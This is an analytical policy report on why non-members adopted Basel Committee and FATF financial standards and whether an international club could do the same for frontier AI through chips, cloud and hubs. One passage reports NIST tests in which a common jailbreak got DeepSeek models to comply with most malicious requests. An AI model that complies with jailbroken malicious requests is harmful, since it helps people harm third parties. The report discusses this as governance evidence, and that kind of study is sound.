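# What let financial clubs bind non-members, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

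## Financial clubs, their reach beyond members, and the proposal to copy them for AI

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are international bodies that write rules for banks and other financial firms. The Basel Committee's best-known rules set how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses. FATF's rules cover money laundering and the financing of terrorism. A few rich states founded each body, and neither can make law, but many countries that had no part in writing the rules have put them into their own law. Since 2023, researchers in AI policy have proposed that states copy this arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

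Whether an AI club would work depends on why other countries followed the financial clubs' rules. In this report, a *club* is a small group of states that writes rules among its members and expects others to follow them. An *outsider* (or non-member) is a state that had no vote on the club's rule.

### Two clubs in finance

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a set of rich industrial countries, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, they acted after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets, notably the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt. The Committee first met in February 1975 and is based in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Its members are central banks and banking supervisors, so its meetings bring together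 specialists rather than diplomats. Membership has grown to 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by KNF, Poland's financial supervisor.

The Committee became famous for its 1988 capital accord. According to Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, the accord began with the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. US regulators wanted banks to hold more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything), but they did not want American banks to bear a cost that foreign banks escaped. So the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed between themselves on one definition of capital and one formula that weights each class of assets by its risk. Under such a formula, a bank with an 8 percent minimum needs $8 of capital for $100 of ordinary loans, but only $1.60 for $100 of a safer asset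 weighted at one fifth.

Intense negotiations among the G10 followed. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they worried that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in the two biggest financial centres. The G10 central bankers adopted the guidelines in December 1987 and gave themselves until 1992 to reach the minimum. The United States and Britain had written most of the guidelines, and even some members of the club followed their lead.

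The Group of Seven (G7), a smaller group of large industrial democracies, founded FATF later, at its Paris summit in July 1989. *35 years of 40 Recommendations* (Karataev, 2025) describes FATF as a response to the growing threat of drug money. *FATF Publications*, a page by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, also names the G7 as founder, while Simmons credits the OECD, a wider group of mostly rich countries. The two accounts are closer than they look because the G7 had partners from the start. LatestLaws, a legal website, lists the European Commission and eight other countries alongside the seven.

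FATF's founders adopted its original forty Recommendations in April 1990. Among other things, these call on governments to criminalize the laundering of drug profits, pass laws allowing the state to seize criminal assets, and prohibit anonymous bank accounts. Recommendations on terrorist financing followed in October 2001. Members also inspect one another. A team examines each member's laws and their enforcement, and the full membership then discusses the result. For several years, Turkey was the only member that had not criminalized money laundering. Simmons reports that it changed its laws significantly after FATF sanctioned it. FATF also publishes lists of states, including non-members, whose controls it finds seriously deficient.

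### Rules without legal force

None of these standards is a treaty. According to KNF's page, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its guidelines are not legally binding. FATF calls its rules recommendations. Lawyers call such standards *soft law*, meaning written standards that states announce and expect one another to follow, without a legal duty to do so. A soft rule gains legal force only when a body with the power to legislate writes it into law. The European Union did this with the Basel rules when it based its Capital Adequacy Directive on the G10 guidelines. The directive took effect in January 1996 and was binding on member states.

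Why finance works this way is partly a matter of speed. International finance has no counterpart to the World Trade Organization, and Simmons finds binding conventions rare outside Europe. The usual method is for a small number of national regulators to work briefly and intensively on one narrow issue and to come out with a nonbinding text. Markets change too fast for a detailed treaty, which governments must first negotiate, then ratify, then turn into legislation. (Anyone who has watched AI models replace one another will see why the method appeals to people who want rules for AI.)

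A club therefore "binds" an outsider when the outsider changes its law because refusing would leave it worse off than complying. The outsider may well have preferred that the club had never written the rule. Simmons argues that most of the convergence in financial rules during the 1980s and 1990s came less from mutual adjustment than from decisions that the dominant centres made alone and imposed on everyone else. Once New York and London have changed their rules, a smaller centre cannot return to the earlier situation.

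Indonesia shows how much an outsider may be willing to pay. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s its supervisors began phasing in the 8 percent ratio, although the estimated price of bringing the banks up to that level was nearly 15 percent of the country's yearly output. (Indonesia was also asking the International Monetary Fund for help, and the Basel standards came up in every such discussion with the Asian countries concerned, so the banks' reputation was not the only thing at stake. It also expected to recover much of the money by selling the banks afterwards.)

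The best single measure of the Basel Committee's reach is a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which Simmons cites. By 1994 all 129 countries in the survey had capital requirements, and 92 percent, or about 119, reported a risk-weighted method like Basel's. Only a dozen or so countries had a seat on the Committee, so more than a hundred of those reporting such a method must have been non-members.

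The countries described their own rules to the institution that houses the Committee, and Simmons allows that the numbers may be exaggerated. The numbers also cover rules on the books, which supervisors may not enforce, and she left open how well the Asian centres would carry out theirs. The 100 percent is weak evidence of Basel's influence, since a country might regulate bank capital for its own reasons. The 92 percent is stronger evidence, because it is hard to believe that more than a hundred governments arrived at the same weighting method independently within about six years of its publication.

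FATF had achieved less by that stage. Simmons called the convergence on money laundering hard fought and far from complete. By 2001, almost all industrialized countries agreed that laundering should be a crime, but much of Asia outside Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong had not made it one. Few countries had adopted the American practice of reporting every cash transaction above 10,000 dollars. The same great powers backed both clubs, so the founders' power alone cannot explain why outsiders followed.

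### The AI supply chain in plain words

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine its output for any given input. During *training*, a computer passes enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the output improves. *Running* the model means using the finished weights to compute an answer to new input.

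Both kinds of work take *compute*, or processing power, which specialists count in arithmetic operations or in chips. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running an advanced model takes far less compute than creating it, so many more firms and states can run such a model, once they have it, than could have made it.

The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for this sort of calculation. A frontier model needs a great many of them working together in *data centres*, large buildings with the power supply and fast internal networks that the chips require. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that the centres that trained and ran advanced models at the time held tens of thousands of accelerators. Because these centres cost so much to build, developers often use *cloud* computing instead, paying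 to use machines that a provider keeps. A few very large companies dominate the business, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some AI developers are part of such a company, and others have tied themselves closely to one, as OpenAI had to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon when the paper was written.

Developers release a finished model as either *closed* or *open-weight*. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to its servers over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Weights differ from chips in a way that matters to regulators, because copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, whereas a chip held by one state is unavailable to any other. Trager and colleagues describe chips as "rivalrous", a term from economics, and this is one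 reason they think compute may be the easiest input to control across borders, ahead of data and algorithms.

### How the financial precedent entered AI policy

In the summer of 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They named FATF among the precedents for a body that would set international standards for advanced models and perhaps monitor compliance. They observed that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they believe it serves their interests, but warned that a club of like-minded states, though it decides more easily, may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

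Trager and colleagues followed within weeks with a proposal for an organisation that would certify whole states rather than companies, with trade in AI products and chips depending on the certificate. They modelled it on FATF and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping. In 2024, Heim and colleagues applied the precedent to cloud computing and suggested a FATF-like body to oversee compute. They suggested that one way to enforce the scheme would be a "club approach" that reserves advanced chips for states that adhere to it. They also acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Most governments want to suppress organised crime and terrorist financing, but some may decide to attract AI business by regulating it lightly.

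AI policy has also borrowed a smaller idea from finance, which is easy to confuse with the club. Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the proposal as a natural extension of the practice's "success in finance".

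Perhaps it is, but a state imposes such checks on companies within its reach. This does not explain why a different state, with cloud companies of its own, would impose them too. Heim and colleagues concede that a country acting alone may drive providers and customers to places with looser rules. Customer checks could be a large part of what an AI club asks of outsiders, but the club would need something else to make them agree.

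The proposals differ on why outsiders follow FATF. Ho and colleagues say they do so out of self-interest, while Heim and colleagues say that a state's unimpeded access to American banks depends on compliance. Both can be true, since a state that fears losing its access has an interest in complying. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If outsiders comply because the rule itself is attractive, a club needs only to publish the rule and help others put it into practice. If they comply because they fear losing access, a club needs something to withhold that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

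### The test

A simple inequality keeps the two apart. Let $c$ be what it costs an outsider to follow the rule, and $g$ what it gains by staying lax while others are strict. Let $r$ be the reward that markets give for following the rule, apart from any threat. Finally, let $p$ be the chance that somebody sees a breach, $q$ the chance that the club then cuts off access, and $L$ the loss from the cut after the outsider has turned to whatever substitutes it can find. A state that complies collects $r$ and pays $c$. A state that refuses collects $g$ and faces an expected loss of $p \cdot q \cdot L$. It complies when

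$$r + p \cdot q \cdot L > c + g$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $c$ is 3, $g$ is 2 and $r$ is 1, so that the expected loss must exceed 4. If the outsider would lose 20 from a cut in access and a breach has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, the club must be ready to cut access in more than 40 percent of the cases it discovers. If a substitute reduces the outsider's loss to 8, the expected loss is only 0.5 × 1 × 8 = 4 even when the club punishes every breach it discovers, so the outsider refuses. If $r$ were 6 instead of 1, the outsider would comply without any threat.

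Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely, and a government is not a single decision-maker doing a calculation. The inequality is useful because it shows how the terms combine. The reward is a separate term and can be enough to satisfy the inequality on its own. The threat is a product of three terms, so if any one of them is close to zero, the other two hardly matter.

Behind the threat there is also the question of whether the club has anything to cut. It does if its members control a *hub*, a country or firm through which so many transactions or supplies pass that others find it costly to avoid. Put in order, the test then asks five questions of any club, in banking or in AI:

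1. Does an outsider do better by copying the rule or by refusing it, before anyone makes a threat? This sets $r$ against $c$ and $g$.
2. Do outsiders depend on a hub that the club's members control?
3. How much does an outsider lose if the club cuts its access, once it has found or built what it can instead? This is $L$.
4. How cheaply can others see whether it complies? The cheaper this is, the higher $p$ can go.
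5. Will the states at the hub act together, cutting off those who break the rule and keeping access open for those who follow it? On this depends $q$, and also whether an outsider has any reason to believe that compliance will spare it.

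## Whether the rule rewards outsiders for copying it or for refusing

The Basel capital standards spread much further than the rules against money laundering. Simmons attributes the difference to how each rule affected the profits of banks and companies in other countries. Her explanation is useful for AI because it distinguishes between individual rules rather than whole clubs, and a single club might write several AI rules, some of which spread much further than others.

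### A dominant centre and everyone else

Simmons starts with a dominant financial centre changing one of its rules. In her cases the centre is the United States, often with Britain. She assumes the centre acts for domestic reasons, such as protecting its own investors, and keeps the rule even if nobody follows. Its home market is so large that it loses less by trying to change everyone else's rules than by giving up its own.

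How other countries react depends on how the new rule affects the profits of firms in their territory. Regulators elsewhere gain by copying the rule if any place without it looks risky to do business in, or if foreign firms must meet it before they can sell in the centre's market. But a rule can also create business for those who ignore it. When a group of states stops selling goods to a country, a seller outside the group can charge that country more. Simmons also imagines a medicine that US authorities have not approved. If Mexican authorities judge it safe, they have a strong reason to allow its sale, which is more lucrative because American pharmacies don't sell it.

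Whether the centre minds is a separate matter. Economists call a harm that one party causes and another bears a *negative externality*. Simmons reasons that the centre would sensibly spend political effort up to the size of the harm that other countries' reactions cause it. If the harm is small, it can leave them alone. Combining the incentive with the harm gives four cases:

| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by refusing |
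|---|---|---|
| **Refusal harms the centre** | Market pressure does most of the work. An international body spreads information and gives technical help. *Bank capital* | Rules converge only under political pressure, usually through a body that inspects and punishes. *Money laundering* |
| **Refusal does the centre little harm** | Market pressure works alone. Any international body is weak or decorative. *Company accounts* | Little convergence, and little effort by the centre to bring it about. *Sharing information on securities fraud* |

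Money laundering calls for the strongest institution because launderers can move to the next lax country. The centre therefore does better to build a body with wide reach, whereas it could bargain with countries or threaten them directly if two or three identifiable ones caused all the harm. The body has to inspect countries, since they have reason to misdescribe what they do, and share out the burden of punishing them.

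The framework would be circular if the only evidence that copying benefits countries were that they copied. Simmons partly avoids this problem by reporting what bankers and officials said about their own interests. Her four cases are a weaker test than a random sample of rules would be, because she chose them to illustrate the four combinations. She admits that one case, securities fraud, fits badly. She expected little cooperation on it, yet by the end of 1997 US regulators had more than ninety bilateral information-sharing agreements, and she concluded that she had probably underestimated the harm to the United States.

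### Bank capital

Banks lend heavily to one another. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks averaged about 58 percent of banks' total assets in countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements. A thinly capitalised bank abroad could therefore harm the centre by bringing down its American lenders.

Outsiders have an incentive to copy the rule because it reassures foreign lenders. A bank in New York that considers lending to a bank in Bangkok knows little about the borrower's books, and a recognised capital rule gives it some assurance. In 1995 Bernard Fraser, governor of Australia's central bank, said that if countries outside the G10 did not follow, their banks risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions" when competing for business. Few banks can overcome that reputation by competing on price alone.

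Some of the behaviour Simmons reports looks more like signalling than obedience. By the end of 1993, the G10's international banks held more capital than the minimum, often much more, although this is weaker evidence of signalling than it might seem because cautious banks keep a margin above any legal minimum. Thailand set its surviving banks a ratio of 8.5 percent, above the Basel minimum of 8. Ratios did not rise endlessly, because at some point extra capital costs more than the added reputation is worth.

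Later versions of the standards are a harder test, because they take more work to apply. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020), the draft introduction to *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, repeats an estimate that the 2004 version can require over 200 million calculations for a large bank, whereas a competent clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement under the 1988 accord on the back of an envelope. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised less connected countries to take their time, but many went ahead anyway. In a 2018 survey of 100 countries outside the Basel Committee, 40 had rules based on the second or third version.

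Jones and her colleagues interviewed more than two hundred regulators, bankers and experts for studies of eleven countries and regions, and found that reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards. Politicians wanted foreign investors, large banks wanted to open branches abroad, and regulators wanted to keep up with their foreign peers or were listening to the IMF and the World Bank. In January 2016, for example, three days after sanctions were lifted, the governor of Iran's central bank announced that he would move quickly to the latest standards, hoping to reassure the foreign banks he wanted back.

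These motives lead countries to announce the rule more reliably than to enforce it, because markets reward only what they can see. In 2015, 26 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had adopted at least one component of the later standards, but none had adopted more than 13 of the 22 components. Jones describes "mock compliance", in which regulators adopt the rule but don't enforce it. They are likely to do this when foreigners reward the rule but powerful people at home dislike it. Small domestic banks, for example, pay the full cost of complying and have no foreign business to gain.

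### Money laundering

A bank gains little from refusing criminals' deposits if nobody punishes it for taking them. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated laundering as a crime, and its strict reporting rules made secrecy elsewhere more valuable. Swiss officials had long said that bank secrecy contributed to their country's standard of living. Bankers in Liechtenstein said that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity posed "a direct threat to Liechtenstein's basic competitiveness".

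The Seychelles went further with its Economic Development Act, which promised anonymity, immunity from criminal prosecution and protection of all assets to anyone who put more than 10 million dollars into approved investment schemes. It could ask for that much only because other countries had stopped making such offers. In February 1996 FATF publicly opposed the law, and its president called it "an incitement to criminals throughout the world". The Seychelles thus became one of the first non-members that FATF sanctioned.

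The harm to the United States was large but hard to measure. Estimates of the drug profits passing through its financial system ran as high as 100 billion dollars a year. The United States had tried to act alone through the Kerry Amendment, with few results. Any convergence that followed came from what Simmons calls "hardball political pressure".

### Company accounts

Accounting rules reached foreign companies with hardly any politics. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required any company listed on an American stock exchange to report under American accounting rules. The German carmaker Daimler-Benz wanted a listing in New York, so it restated its results. Its 1993 profit of DM615 million under German rules became a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones.

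Investors were stunned, but other companies still had reason to follow, because the exchange gave access to the largest pool of share capital in the world and the cost of adjusting arose only once. In 1996 Veba, then Germany's fourth-largest company, adopted the American rules too. So did Easdaq, a new European stock market set up on the initiative of the European Commission. An international committee was writing its own accounting standards, but American regulators gave it little support. They did not need it, since bad accounts in Frankfurt mostly misled investors there.

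When the reward goes to companies, they can often collect it individually, even if their government does nothing. Daimler, for example, could restate its accounts whatever German law required. That may be enough if the goal is to change how foreign companies behave, but not if the goal is to change foreign law so that it also covers companies with no interest in the centre's market.

### Why the last hold-outs gain most

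As more countries adopt a capital rule, the ones without it stand out more, and refusing becomes less attractive. Refusing a money-laundering rule becomes more attractive as others adopt it because, as Simmons points out, the fewer countries offer secrecy, the better the terms each can demand. Whenever FATF wins over a government, that government's former customers move to the countries that still offer secrecy.

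The compliance condition, $r + p \cdot q \cdot L > c + g$, shows how quickly this can defeat a club. (It is a simplification made for this comparison; Simmons gives no formula.) Take a country with $c + g = 3$, a market reward $r$ of 0.5 and a loss $L$ of 10 if the club cuts its access. It complies when

$$0.5 + 10 \cdot p \cdot q > 3, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \cdot q > 0.25$$

Here $p \cdot q$ is the chance that the club both notices a breach and punishes it. Now suppose that $c$ is 1 and that the lax countries, or havens, share a fixed amount of dirty business worth 18 equally between them:

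| Havens left | Gain $g$ for each | What $p \cdot q$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 18 | 1.85, which is impossible |

A threat of this size need only be moderately credible when there are nine havens, but it must be almost certain to be carried out when there are two. When only one haven is left, even a certain threat is not enough to make it comply.

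Real havens are not quite so secure. As they grow scarce and expensive, some criminals will give up on them, so the total business shrinks. The centre can also concentrate on the few remaining targets and threaten them with a penalty worse than 10. Direct pressure on individual countries makes sense at this stage. A club can therefore bring in the last few countries if it can raise the penalty faster than the temptation to hold out grows, but it should expect them to take more pressure than the first few.

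### Sorting AI rules

The same sorting works for AI if one asks who bears the harm when a developer ignores the rule. Some failures hit the customer. A company that lets an AI system read its contracts loses out if the system leaks them, and it has reason to pay for a more secure one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of case. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

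$$a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the effective amount of data used for safety training, $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and $\beta$ describes how quickly more data reduces it. Firms can do some of this training themselves or pay the provider to do it.

In the model, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The provider may spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit. So the market rewards safety, but not enough to produce as much as a regulator might want. Tsoy limits the result to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophic risks.

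Other failures harm someone who is not a party to the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a user who makes intimate images of another person without consent. The user gets what he wanted, and the person depicted is harmed. The same report warns that a developer who delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Testing standards therefore fall into more than one category. Tests of whether a product is reliable and secure resemble bank capital rules. Tests of whether it could help a stranger build a weapon are closer to the duty to report suspicious deposits, a burden that a firm bears for other people's benefit.

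Limits on capability or training most clearly reward countries that refuse them. If a club forbids its developers to train models above a certain size, a country that permits larger models gains the customers who still want what those models could do, much as Mexico gains from the medicine its neighbour has not approved. Each country that joins the club also leaves those outside it with one fewer competitor. The limit itself gives buyers nothing they would pay for. The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion piece drawing on conversations with large Asian companies, argues that slower development does not by itself make a chief executive more willing to connect an AI agent to the payroll.

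Industry leaders seem to sort the rules in a similar way. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) reports a disagreement at a Salesforce conference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for slower development, wanted the industry to "set standards for everyone". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws and said a company should hold back a product if it is not confident the product is safe. Huang's position is reasonable for failures that drive customers away, but Amodei's makes more sense for a restriction that would ruin any company that followed it alone.

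Training limits also make it less safe to assume that the centre will keep its rule whatever others do. Even over bank capital, US regulators did not want to move alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes governments weighing safety measures against progress at home, particularly when they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. If the centre is tempted to drop the rule, the framework no longer applies as it stands.

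### What customers have rewarded so far

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy, but most of it fits this sorting. Buyers do seem willing to pay for their own protection. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and participants who used an AI service that personalised its output with their data bid more than the optimum. However, few real certificates can offer such a complete guarantee.

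*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers cannot tell responsible AI from irresponsible AI sold with the same words, so they discount everyone's claims equally. As a result, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one makes similar claims at less expense. Both papers propose outside checks, such as certificates or audits, as the remedy. The Basel ratio filled this gap in trust for banks, which is the best argument that an AI club could create a market reward where little exists now.

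Customers don't seem to want outside safety checks badly enough to support a thriving business in them. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by the site Formosa Deportiva, describes a handful of small evaluators, mostly nonprofits, with no settled answer on who should fund them. The largest US developers had by then endorsed outside evaluation, though under political pressure and after several public accidents.

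Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more dramatic test. In late February 2026 the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its chatbot Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Military Times' *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), Claude then passed ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time. Semafor's *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) adds that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal.

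The surge in downloads is weak evidence that customers reward restrictions, because people who download an app have paid nothing for it, and they were responding to a famous political fight rather than to a safety test. In Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026), the company says that daily sign-ups had tripled since November, so part of the growth must have come before the dispute. Meanwhile the Pentagon, a very large customer, was punishing the company for its restrictions by labelling it a supply chain risk. One estimate put defence contracts at only about 5 percent of Anthropic's business, but the label also threatened its sales to other defence contractors, and in September an appeals court upheld it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A restriction makes the product worse for a buyer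 who wants the forbidden use, so a company can lose sales by adopting one.

The evidence on harm to third parties concerns the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek's models with openly malicious requests that used a common *jailbreak*, wording that gets around a model's refusals. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them drew 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. An American open-weight model used for comparison drew about a fifth fewer queries in its first month.

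An American agency testing a Chinese rival is not neutral, and the download figure starts from the month DeepSeek released the model that made it famous. The figures show that weak safeguards against misuse did not keep users away, but not that anyone chose DeepSeek *because* it was easy to misuse, since it was also cheap. Some governments did restrict its use when their own security was at stake. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked the app on official devices.

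### How many hold-outs are too many

Bank regulators can tolerate a few hold-outs. Jones notes that a banking crisis in a small, poor country does little damage elsewhere because its banks have few connections abroad. In January 2019, Ethiopia was the only one of her eleven cases that had adopted no component of the later Basel standards, and this did not make New York less safe. A single hold-out can do more harm in money laundering, since one haven can serve criminals from everywhere, but the harm still grows with the amount of money that passes through it.

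For AI, whether the rule rewards outsiders for copying it or for refusing depends on the harm. A country that tolerates unreliable chatbots mostly hurts the people who use them. But someone who deliberately misuses AI, for example to build a weapon, needs only one sufficiently capable model that will help. If he can reach that model over the internet, refusals by twenty others achieve very little.

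Accidents fall in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten developers has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a system and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 percent. If nine of them follow a rule that removes their risk, the chance falls to the 2 percent from the hold-out. Winning over the nine was clearly worthwhile, unless their customers and researchers move to the hold-out and make it more reckless. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real developers, so the example shows only why partial compliance is worth more against accidents than against people who can switch to a developer that doesn't follow the rule.

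For these severe harms, a country's refusal to adopt the rule matters only if somebody there can build or obtain a model capable of causing them. Few countries can build one at present. An AI club might therefore need to persuade far fewer governments than the Basel Committee did, but it would have to persuade nearly all of them.

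## Whether outsiders depend on a hub: financial centres compared with chips, cloud and talent

Some of the governments that an AI club needs will be better off refusing to cooperate, and the club can change their minds only by threatening to withhold something they use. In finance, that was access to New York and London. Those cities are widely seen as having been central to finance, and people now describe Nvidia or Taiwan as central to AI. Comparing the two cases requires a measurable definition of "central".

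### Counting ties in finance

*The Political Economy of Global Finance* (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, 2013) treats the financial system as a network. Each country is a *node*, and a *tie* joins two countries when people or firms in one have lent to or invested in the other. Ties have a direction, so if Japanese banks hold assets in the United States, an arrow runs from Japan to the United States. A separate arrow runs back if American banks hold assets in Japan. A country's *in-degree* is the number of other countries with arrows pointing to it.

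A network is *flat* if most countries receive about the same number of arrows, and *hierarchical* if nearly every country has an arrow to one or two central countries and the others have few ties among themselves.

An invented example shows how the counting works. Each row gives the percentage of one country's foreign investments that goes to each of the other four.

| Investor | in A | in B | in C | in D | in E |
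|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 82 | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 70 | 20 | – | 5 | 5 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 5 | – | 5 |
| E | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

We draw an arrow wherever a share exceeds 7.5 percent, the cut-off that Oatley and colleagues use. A receives arrows from all four other countries, so its in-degree is 4. B receives them from A, C and D, for an in-degree of 3. C, D and E receive none. All seven arrows point to two countries, and the median in-degree is zero.

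Suppose instead that every country places 25 percent in each of the other four. There are then twenty arrows, and every country has an in-degree of 4. A's in-degree hasn't changed, but A is no longer a hub, because an investor shut out of A has three other places that are just as good. So a high in-degree indicates a hub only if most other countries have a low one.

The results also depend on the cut-off. At 5 percent, the small holdings of A and B count, so C, D and E each rise from 0 to 2. Oatley and colleagues repeated their own analysis at 5 percent and their conclusions changed little, so the real hierarchy is less sensitive to the cut-off than this toy example.

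Two networks use real data. The first uses figures from the Bank for International Settlements on what banks in 24 countries held abroad between 2000 and 2010, and weights each tie by the amount of money. The ties grew over the decade, most of all those to the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. The second uses an International Monetary Fund survey of foreign shares and bonds held by investors in 68 countries in 2009. It applies the 7.5 percent rule, so a small investor counts as much as a large one. Argentina, for example, had more than 80 percent of its foreign portfolio in the United States and less than 1 percent in Australia, so the network has an arrow from Argentina to the United States but none to Australia.

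In the portfolio network, the United States was an important host for 72 percent of the countries and Britain for 35 percent. The median country was not an important host for any other. Germany and Luxembourg were hubs within Europe, but East Asia had no such regional hub.

These are small samples from more than fifteen years ago, and Oatley and colleagues present them as initial evidence. A known flaw in the bank figures probably biases the results against their conclusion. The figures can count an American bank's Irish subsidiary as Irish, which makes tax havens look more central than they are and the real centres less so.

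Oatley and colleagues mainly studied how crises spread, which provides a rough check on whether the arrows mean anything. In 1982, sixteen Latin American governments defaulted on debts worth 147 percent of the capital of the eight largest American banks, yet no large American bank failed because of it. After the American mortgage crisis of 2008, twenty-three European countries had significant banking crises. The comparison is imperfect, as Oatley and colleagues admit, because the Latin American defaults began with governments rather than banks. Other countries were more exposed to trouble in the United States than the United States was to trouble in any of them. A club needs this one-sided dependence to threaten outsiders without suffering as much as they do.

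### Why a centre stays central

The international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to become more even over time as new connections filled the gaps, but Oatley and colleagues expect financial networks to become more uneven. They borrow a model from network science that has two parts. *Fitness* is whatever makes a country attractive in itself, such as sound regulation or a capable central bank. *Preferential attachment* is the tendency of new ties to form where many already exist.

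In finance, preferential attachment works through liquidity, the ease of selling something quickly at a fair price. An investor who may need to sell a bond tomorrow wants a market with many buyers, so he goes where other investors already are. His arrival makes the market more liquid for the next investor.

A common way to write the model gives country $i$ a chance of attracting the next tie equal to

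$$P_i = \frac{f_i \, k_i}{\sum_j f_j \, k_j}$$

where $f_i$ is its fitness, $k_i$ is its in-degree, and the sum runs over all countries. Suppose a sixth country joins the invented network and all five existing ones are equally fit. A then has a 4/7 chance of attracting it, or 57 percent, and B has 43 percent. B would have to be a third fitter than A just to draw level. If the newcomer chooses A, the in-degrees become 5 and 3, and B must now be two-thirds fitter. (C, D and E have no chance at all under this formula, so modellers often give every node a small starting value.)

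With the real figures of 72 and 35 percent, Britain would need to be about twice as fit as the United States to have an even chance of attracting the next investor. Nobody has measured fitness on such a scale, so this only illustrates how large the leader's advantage might be.

Winecoff (2016), in *Why Is the U.S. Still So Important*, compares the American position to Microsoft Office. He no longer thought Office was better than its competitors, but he wrote his article in it because he knew his colleagues could open the file. A financial centre can likewise keep its position after losing the qualities that first attracted users.

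The 2008 crisis was a good test of this dependence because it began in the United States and badly damaged the reputation of American finance. Yet foreign money flowed into the country that autumn. Winecoff's *Structural power and the global financial crisis* (2015) finds that the prominence of the United States and Britain in global banking continued and even grew, while continental Europe lost ground and the large emerging economies did not enter the core. Oatley and colleagues argue that this happened because there was no suitable alternative, since Europe was struggling with its own debts and China's currency was not fully convertible.

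They do not think a centre lasts forever. If rivals become fitter while habit keeps investors in place, pressure can build until the network shifts suddenly. London lost its place to New York in the era of two world wars and the Depression, decades after the American economy had outgrown the British one. A hub held in place by preferential attachment can therefore give its owner power for a long time, with little warning of when that power will end.

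### The power to see and the power to cut off

A country where everyone keeps money still needs a way to use that position. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, distinguish two powers that a hub can give a state. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else, is the power to see what passes through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to limit or punish other people's use of it. In the compliance condition, the panopticon effect raises $p$, the chance that somebody notices a breach, and the chokepoint effect inflicts the loss $L$.

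*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a situation in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman argue that a state also needs physical or legal authority over the network's hub, as well as laws and agencies that can order the hub to hand over information or refuse someone access. If several states share the hubs, they may have to coordinate.

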